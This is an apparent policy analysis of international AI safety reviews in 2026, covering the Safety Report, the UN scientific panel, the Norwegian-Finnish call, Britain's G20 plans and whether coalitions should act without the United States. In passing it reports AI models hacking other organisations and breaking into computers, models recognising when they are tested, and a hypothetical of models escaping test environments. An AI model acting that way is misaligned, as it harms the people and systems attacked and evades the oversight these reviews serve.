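At the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which overlapped with the Dialogue, a research institute under China's industry ministry launched an international initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. It asked organisations around the world to pool their testing methods and resources. This could help countries that have no testing institute of their own, though participants could still test unreleased models only if companies gave them access. Chinese officials were supporting the UN's process while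 building institutions, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which China would have more influence.

Governments did not negotiate a declaration in Geneva. The General Assembly's resolution provides only for the co-chairs to summarise the discussion, so a government that disagrees with the summary loses nothing by not objecting.

The preparations may prove more informative than the speeches. The organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The consultation came before the panel's report, so the ranking can't show whether the report changed any minds, but it does provide a baseline. If the organisers ask the same question before the New York session and more governments choose safety,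 the panel may be part of the reason, though the year's incidents would probably be a bigger one.

### Who has used the reports?

The clearest examples of people using the Safety Report involve its 2025 edition, which the United States still backed. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published by an international group of researchers in May 2025, explicitly built on that edition. A California working group also drew on it, among many other sources, in a report that helped shape the state's frontier AI law of September 2025. That law covers several of the world's leading developers, and California passed it while the federal government was rejecting international oversight. The Safety Report's contribution to the law is hard to judge because California's legislators had been arguing about similar rules since early 2024.

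The best evidence of the 2026 reports' reach comes from a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. Participants thought that international forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the two reports. The list included disrupted labour markets, biological threats, loss of personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Some added that the UN panel had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. If so, the panel has modestly changed what UN diplomats discuss.

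These opinions came from people who already followed AI policy closely, so they are weak evidence about ministers or company executives. The two reports agree on the risks, but they are not independent confirmations, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both groups of experts read much the same research.

When governments acted later in the year, they tended to cite sources other than the UN panel. Hallas (2026) reports in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the leaders who issued the September call for control wanted the UN to consider a new oversight body, an idea that echoed a proposal by Anthropic. The panel's effect is hard to trace because its mandate would not have let it make such a proposal, and a government that was only better informed by the panel has no specific recommendation to credit.

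The British prime minister's change of emphasis in November is even more telling. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI systems could improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this warning to his conversations over the previous few days with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. The institute had written to him about the growing risks on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

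Britain commissioned the Safety Report and still provides its secretariat, yet a letter and some phone calls seem to have moved its prime minister. This is partly because AISI tests new models itself and can tell ministers about them within days. The Safety Report may have helped indirectly, since AISI's staff also work on it. But if Britain's own prime minister gets his most urgent information elsewhere, the report is unlikely to have more influence on governments that had no part in commissioning it.

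The US government has also taken a step towards what the reviewers found was needed, though there is no sign that it was following them. Both reports identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The order came out a month before the UN panel's report, and officials and scientists can reach similar conclusions because they are looking at the same models.

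It is equally hard to tell whether the reviews influenced companies. The developers that signed the Paris call in November agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit. These promises would fill gaps that the reviewers had identified. But OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted over the summer that their models had hacked other organisations, which gave them a more pressing reason to sign than a scientific report did.

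| | Output | Reach | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Strong: detailed and ready for the New Delhi summit | Good among policy specialists, uncertain beyond them | Little that anyone can trace |
| UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | Fair: finished on time, but broad and short on detail | Wide, because the panel presented it to all UN members | A wider discussion of safety at the UN |
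| Global Dialogue, Geneva | Weak: a meeting without a negotiated text | Very wide | None visible yet |

The last column is provisional because legislators often take years to turn evidence into law, and the two reports were less than a year old in December 2026.

### Has anyone started a new review?

Between October and early December 2026, governments and other sponsors announced several international initiatives on frontier AI, but apparently no new review with a named sponsor and a published mandate. The Paris call is a declaration. France's proposed G7 group came closest to a review. According to UA.News, Le Hénanff said after the American refusal that France would keep promoting the idea in Europe with help from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and safety, and Inria, a public research institute. A European group could probably start sooner than one that needed American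 agreement.

Burnham hopes the G20 will agree to a "Manchester Compact" when it meets in Manchester in November 2027. The compact would require developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and would let independent experts check how they manage those risks. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could eventually lead to joint assessments. Few people yet know what form the compact will take, and it will need the approval of the United States and China, according to a Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

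On 4 December King Charles presented a set of principles at Buckingham Palace that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had helped to write. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. They also don't assign anyone to check whether the companies follow them.

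After a summer of serious incidents, governments and companies mostly made promises. The existing reviewers still have no right to investigate an incident, and none of these initiatives has yet given that right to anyone else.

### Would American support have made much difference?

CSIS argued in 2025 that Washington's rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. This is hard to dispute when it comes to decisions, since any rules the Dialogue produced for testing models before release would matter most in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are.

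The argument is weaker for the reports. American backing would have given the reviewers more evidence only if the government had also released unpublished test results or urged companies to release theirs, and it did neither for the 2025 edition. That edition had the same chair, sponsor and type of mandate as the 2026 edition, but it also had American backing. Researchers and at least one American state used it, while the new federal administration largely ignored it. If American endorsement were the main thing the 2026 edition lacked, the 2025 edition should have influenced governments much more, and it is hard to find signs that it did. The comparison is imperfect because the administration changed just before publication, and a president who supported the report might have used it.

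American membership has not guaranteed results elsewhere either. The G7, which includes the United States, updated the reporting scheme of its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2026. A month later, its leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts, according to Tanner and colleagues. The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China was slow to start, even though only two governments had to agree on how it would work. The United States also takes part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, yet Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in the effort to negotiate a binding treaty.

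Governments that did support the reviews have not always acted on them. The EU backed the Safety Report and praised independent science in Geneva, but in the same summer it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. This is only indirect evidence, because those obligations cover sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, rather than frontier models themselves. Still, it suggests that a government can accept a scientific warning and then decide that its companies need more time.

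American policy may still have influenced that decision. European politicians worry that strict rules will hold back their companies while American rivals face few restrictions. But this pressure comes from the US government's reluctance to regulate at home, and signing a review would not have removed it, because an administration could endorse every finding in the Safety Report and still pass no laws. People who blame weak uptake on American absence often confuse the refusal to sign with the refusal to regulate.

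In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the London think tank Chatham House name rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and private companies as obstacles to international AI governance. They argue that fast progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction becomes too great. American participation would help with the first obstacle and perhaps the second, but it would do less about the third because companies would still know far more about their models than any government does.

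The months after Chatham House published its paper partly tested its argument. After the summer's incidents, more than 20 governments signed the September call, Australia announced mandatory requirements, and Burnham put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. Governments moved faster after a few break-ins than they had after three years of summits and assessments. But most of what they produced was voluntary, so a crisis of this size was apparently enough to change what leaders said but not to make many of them legislate. The reviews may also have prepared officials to understand the incidents.

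Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. In an interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed why developing countries see the risks differently from the few countries that lead AI development. A health minister without enough computing power for a hospital system may reasonably care more about that shortage than about a model that can hack a bank. This difference would remain even if the United States joined both reviews. It might even grow, because American officials would bring their own priority of promoting the adoption of American technology.

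Even if the United States took part, governments would still have no duty to act. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content of the Paris call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He was criticising Canada's reliance on voluntary promises, and an American signature would not have met his objection. The same applies to the scientific reports, which ask even less of governments than the Paris call.

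Sponsors could correct part of this without American help or a treaty. The British government is expected to reply to a parliamentary committee's report within two months and to say which recommendations it accepts. The two AI reviews make no recommendations, but their sponsors could ask each supporting government to reply to the main findings in writing. For example, a government might have to say whether it agrees that models can recognise tests, and what its own testers are doing about it. A minister could still do nothing, but would have to explain why, and outsiders could tell much more easily whether anyone had used the report.

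## Should a review go ahead without a major power, or wait for it?

Both existing reviews went ahead without American backing, and their scientists published on time. Governments face a harder choice: whether to act on the findings now by agreeing on tests and reporting rules among themselves, or wait until the United States and China will join. Politicians and analysts have given four main answers, and some governments hold more than one.

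### Act now with whoever is willing

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his impatience by comparing AI companies with arms makers. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three military companies had said they were losing control of their products (NTB, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call for control of frontier AI. Støre said the AI companies' own warnings had prompted the call (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

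The best argument for acting now is that a government doesn't need another state's permission to protect its own hospitals and banks. If 20 governments wait for the least willing state, they let it block measures they could take without it.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr add that middle powers have customers the companies want. In their essay for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they call for a common safety agenda and clear red lines in time for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. They think India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could together push companies towards common standards. However, of the five countries they name outside the EU, only South Africa signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch, so the existing coalition is much weaker than the one they describe.

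Støre compared the institution he wants with the International Atomic Energy Agency, his favourite precedent. The comparison is also a difficulty for him, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members.

### Get Washington and Beijing on board

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against a loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. This is a view about what success requires, so it is compatible with starting work before either country has agreed.

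Others want the United States and China to go first. Before Trump and Xi met in September, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued in *Guardrails for the machine age* that national rules were "inherently insufficient" and that global ones needed leadership from the two countries at the frontier. It wanted a binding agreement between them, with outside audits before release and strict containment of models that improve themselves. It reasoned that each laboratory and government fears losing ground if it slows down alone. A deal among middle powers can't remove that fear, because it doesn't include the feared rival. And since the two countries have about 90% of the computing power, an agreement between them would cover nearly all frontier development.

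Cyber diplomacy offers some evidence for this view. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 it agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks deadlocked, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021.

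The writer concludes from this that governments can agree on such norms only when the main adversaries take part, but that a consensus process that takes ten years is too slow for AI. The first lesson favors waiting for a major power, while the second favors going ahead without it. The adversaries' participation may also have achieved little. In December 2015, a few months after the experts had agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

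The Indian Express article proposes several layers of oversight rather than waiting for a single treaty: binding national law where the laboratories are, agreed thresholds that trigger testing, compulsory cross-border incident reporting, a scientific panel, and international verification for only the most capable systems. The writer considers China essential because its open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers would not reach them.

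### Use the United Nations

Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). His ambassador's demand for a consensus-based framework at the UN follows from that view. The argument for including every country is partly moral, since AI will affect all 193 UN member states. It is also practical, because countries with no say in the rules have less reason to respect them, and developers could move to countries that never accepted the rules.

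Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar case when he proposed a framework convention on AI safeguards. In The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*, he also suggests an institution for common technical standards and says that "the global commons are best protected by collective action".

In a framework convention, governments first agree on general duties and a permanent forum for negotiation, then add specific obligations in protocols. Talks on the climate convention began in 1991 and governments adopted the text in 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005.

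A convention doesn't have to wait for every major power. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 has more than 180 parties, including China, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The treaty still helped other countries, because a government that bans cigarette advertising protects its own citizens whatever the United States does. A convention that required members to test AI models before their public services used them could work in the same way, but one that limited training could not, because a model trained elsewhere could still harm its members.

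China and Singapore, the UN's two advocates, are not relying on it alone. China has set up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Singapore's prime minister signed the Norwegian-Finnish call less than a week before Balakrishnan spoke, so Singapore evidently thinks a smaller group can start while the UN deliberates.

### Leave it to national governments

The US administration rejects a global process altogether. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

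A more careful defence of this position is that a bad global rule is harder to correct than a bad national one. Officials in a single country can compare their results with their neighbours' and repeal the rule. If every country has adopted it, there is nothing to compare against, and repeal needs the agreement of many governments. The UN panel itself found the evidence on AI governance thin, so the first global rules could easily be wrong.

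This argument justifies caution about binding global rules, but it is a weak reason to oppose a review, because reviewers could supply the comparisons between countries that it depends on. It also doesn't help a country after a foreign company's AI agents have broken into its computers, since that country never chose the company's testing rules.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call

The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes:

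- Companies should adopt "transparent safety protocols", including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
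- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories address the first request to companies, but only governments can make testing compulsory, and in the second request the signatories don't explicitly ask them to pass such a law. The word "explore" in the third request doesn't commit anyone to creating an institution. Bringing states together would be the easiest of the institution's jobs to start, because governments would need only an agreed trigger and a list of people to contact. Verification would be the hardest, since inspectors would need access to laboratories in countries that haven't signed.

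Press reports disagree about the number of signatories. Asianet Newsable lists 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc reports that Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which would explain the total of 22 leaders. Besides the Nordic and other European states, the list includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that they include both democracies and non-democracies, and that all of them are arguably middle powers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

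Støre and Stubb left the list open, and by 30 October LaForge and Orr had counted more than 30 political leaders on it. If they counted the same way, at least nine had joined in under six weeks.

So far, governments have mostly followed up nationally or in smaller groups. Australia announced compulsory requirements for frontier companies in November. Norway's government was working on an AI safety strategy by October, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). Five of the six governments that first signed the Paris call in November had also signed the Norwegian-Finnish one, so a small core of active countries may be forming. France, the sixth, had stayed out of the Norwegian-Finnish call in September and then launched its own.

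### What could a coalition do with a review's findings?

If reviewers found that a certain kind of model often breaks out of its test environment, a coalition of middle powers would have four main ways to act on the finding without the developers' home government.

Market access is the most powerful source of leverage. LaForge and Orr want the coalition to let companies sell a model in its combined markets only after compulsory testing and an independent audit. The European Union already has some of the necessary powers over general-purpose models. Suppose a company makes a profit of $3 billion a year in the coalition's markets, and the tests, audits and delay would cost it $500 million. The company would comply. But if its own government threatened that, if it complied, it would lose contracts that earned it $4 billion, the company would lose less by leaving the coalition's markets, and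 the audits would never happen.

The coalition would also be at a disadvantage, because its citizens and businesses would get new models late and might not get some at all. Uppsala University (2026) warns that mid-sized states that limit their use of foreign frontier AI risk falling behind irreversibly, both economically and militarily. If they adopt it freely, they become dependent on the states that control it.

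Retaliation is likely. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump had broken off trade talks over it, and that August he threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. China might do the same, as its tariffs on Australian barley during the argument over COVID-19's origins suggest. One country would find such pressure hard to resist, but a group that included the whole EU, Japan and India could resist it much better. The coalition should therefore recruit its largest members before it announces any conditions.

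Pooled testing institutes would be cheap. Britain's AISI spends about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Twenty countries could fund a second institute of that size for £3.3 million each a year. There is demand for one. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Anthropic's Mythos model.

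Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than money. Staff at Britain's AISI work under strict non-disclosure agreements, but a company might fear that each extra government adds a risk of leaks, and so might show a pooled institute less than it shows AISI. The United States could also retaliate by asking companies to withhold new models from the institute, as it did with AISI in September. The institute could still test models already on sale or with published weights.

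The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could combine computing power, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own. It counts more than €20 billion of planned and existing European computing projects that could contribute. Such a partnership would be harder to cut off, and its laboratories could admit reviewers. But the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and a third group of frontier developers might make the others rush more.

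Shared incident reporting is probably the best first step. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Without common definitions, nobody can tell whether Australia or Canada saw the same rise. A shared contact point would also save companies from having to report a breach through a public email address, as OpenAI did in Australia.

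Members would have to admit their own embarrassing failures, as Britain would have had to do after November's attack on its Department for Work and Pensions. Chatham House notes that the British government is considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents. Washington could tell American companies not to report to the coalition, but victims would still have some of the evidence. The administration would also find it awkward to object to something it has agreed to do with China.

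**Procurement** needs the least new law. Governments could refuse to buy any model that independent experts hadn't evaluated, starting with the next contract. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which covers the United States and the EU but not China, generally requires members to treat one another's suppliers equally, so the coalition should apply the same condition to its own developers. Coalition members would have to accept that officials might sometimes go without the best tools, including those for defending government networks.

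They would probably make an exception for defence. On the day Burnham promised the UN that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency, he was due to announce a partnership on military AI with the US Department of War, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. A government that depends on American systems for its security will hesitate to threaten a boycott. The United States could also cut off supplies first. After its June order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, an industry group complained in the European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine".

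### Britain's G20 presidency as a test

The United States and China are both in the G20, so Burnham's plan for the group will test whether a middle power can bring them into an agreement. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an "honest broker" in his UN speech in September. He wants G20 leaders to agree on his proposed Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

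10 Downing Street sets out four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

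The third guardrail would help an international review most because it would give outside experts a reason to be in the laboratory. The first is the hardest to turn into a rule because a government that signed it would be promising something that scientists don't yet know how to deliver. AISI warned Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

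Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to draft principles that each country then put into practice. But that crisis had spread from American banks, and President George W. Bush hosted the first leaders' summit because he wanted other countries' help, whereas Trump does not think he needs help with AI.

The preparations have been modest. Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami later in December 2026. According to the Politico analysis relayed by enikos.gr, organisers are not expected to hold a separate technology session, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate after Trump invited Russia. British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private conversations. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects little more than a speech in Miami. He said negotiators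 usually use their first meeting, in December or January, and another in March to settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree.

Some British officials have two stages in mind. In the first, countries would agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. In the second, they would negotiate a formal agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Washington might well accept the first stage because it resembles the White House's own voluntary accord, but for the same reason that stage might change little in the United States. One MP from Burnham's party complained to Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

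Burnham could also go ahead without the Americans, as the G20 did in Johannesburg in November 2025. The United States stayed away from that summit and refused to join the declaration. The other leaders adopted it anyway, with passages on "human-centered" AI and help for countries on the margins of the digital economy, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But the declaration didn't require any company to open its laboratory, so members could carry it out with little difficulty from the American absence.

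The G20 has discussed AI amicably but demanded little of its members. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the passages on AI never used the language of competition, race or rivalry. He sees this as evidence that the G20 has protected cooperation on AI from its members' other disputes. It may equally show that its diplomats have avoided the subjects on which members disagree. The AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were not binding, and an agreement on independent checks would be a much harder test of its members' willingness to cooperate.

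Britain also has more to lose from a quarrel than South Africa did, because AISI depends on American companies for early access to models. Britain did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish call. The Armenian site Mitk.am cited a person familiar with the government's thinking, who said it feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. In the same article Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of its coordinating role if they could.

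The March meeting should give an early sign of whether the independent checks will stay in the draft. If they are still there by then, and neither major power has asked to remove them, Burnham will have got further than France did in the G7. If they have become voluntary company reports, he will have to choose between keeping the Americans involved and insisting on independent checks.

### What would change the answer?

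Much of the disagreement between the four camps stems from three unanswered questions, which governments could at least partly answer.

Whether a review should go ahead depends heavily on whether companies will cooperate without their government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call although Washington did not, but Anthropic apparently held back a model from AISI when the White House asked it to. Companies therefore seem willing to act alone when their government is indifferent, but much less willing when it objects. The coalition could test this by asking every leading developer for the same access to its next model and publishing which ones agreed, refused or said their government had stopped them. After a year, it would know whether it could rely on companies. If most refused after official pressure, the case for bringing in Washington first would be much stronger.

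The likely length of the absence also matters. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It has gone in and out of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, since the 1980s. This record suggests that a later president might join an AI review and the next might leave it. Sponsors should therefore expect American support to come and go, and plan reviews that can continue without it.

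Nobody can be sure about the next administration before January 2029. If the UN panel's rate of progress continued until then, AI could complete software tasks roughly 12 to 76 times as long as in December 2026. The trend may slow, but even at the lower figure, a review that waited for a new president would examine a very different technology. A federal law on testing would be an earlier sign of change, because it would outlast a president more easily than an executive order. China's position is easier to explore now, because the coalition could ask Beijing to join only the incident reporting. Its reply would show whether it had objected to the whole Norwegian-Finnish call or just to compulsory testing.

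Finally, it is unclear whether delaying a strong agreement would do more harm than accepting a weak one. Burnham faces this dilemma himself. He told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on guardrails, yet his own timetable leads to a summit that month.

Another invented example shows why acting sooner isn't always better. A weak agreement that both major powers accept would prevent 20% of serious AI incidents from the start of 2027. A strong one would prevent 50%, but only from the start of 2029. If there are 100 incidents a year, the weak agreement prevents 60 by the end of 2029 and the strong one prevents 50. But if incidents double every year, from 100 in 2027 to 400 in 2029, the weak agreement prevents 140 and the strong one 200. Rapid growth in harm can therefore be a reason to wait for a stronger agreement. Acting early is better, however, if the strong agreement never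 arrives, or if one early accident could be catastrophic, because no later agreement could undo it.

Shared statistics on AI incidents would help settle how fast the harm is growing. Diplomats would also need to know whether members of weak AI agreements later strengthen them, but existing agreements are too new to show this.

Governments may be able to reduce the conflict between speed and strength. In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments draft plans for an AI crisis now and leave disputes over enforcement, costs and sovereignty until later, when states would approve the plans and bring them into force. Some existing bodies could act without a new agreement. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues propose extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover financial shocks caused by AI. But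 governments in a crisis might not have time to settle the disputes they had postponed.

### How to keep a seat open

A coalition that starts without a major power can still make it easy for that power to join later. Some ways of doing this work better for scientists and others for governments.

| Method | What it offers the absent state | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Experts serve in a personal capacity | Its scientists help write the findings without committing it | Their government may discourage them or stop their funding |
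| Comments on drafts, with published replies | A chance to correct mistakes | Officials may use comments to cause delay |
| Observer status | Its diplomats attend and speak, but cannot vote or block | They may weaken the text and still refuse to sign |
| Separate agreements on separate subjects | It can join incident reporting and decline testing | Every member may choose only the easy parts |

The existing AI reviews already use the first two methods to some extent. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, and American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 Safety Report before their government declined to back it. The Dutch Safety Board went further in the MH17 inquiry by publishing its replies to Russia's objections. AI reviewers should do the same, so that readers can see whether a hostile government has found a real error.

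Observer status suits negotiations better than scientific work. The United States has sent observers to meetings of the landmine treaty's members without joining the treaty. The observers could hear how members dealt with practical problems, and members didn't need American consent to continue. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call could offer observer status to the United States and China. China might accept more readily, because it already says it wants international oversight. If it refused even to observe talks on incident reporting, its support for global governance would look less convincing.

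Separate agreements, like those Barrett preferred for the climate, are the most promising way to get the United States to do more than attend. Sponsors would have to prevent a government from joining the easy agreement and then claiming to have accepted the rest.

The participating states should also decide in advance what happens when an absent state returns. It could vote on future work from its first day, but it should not be able to reopen published findings or adopted rules until the next scheduled revision. Otherwise a government could gain by staying out until the others finish a text and then demanding changes as a condition of joining.
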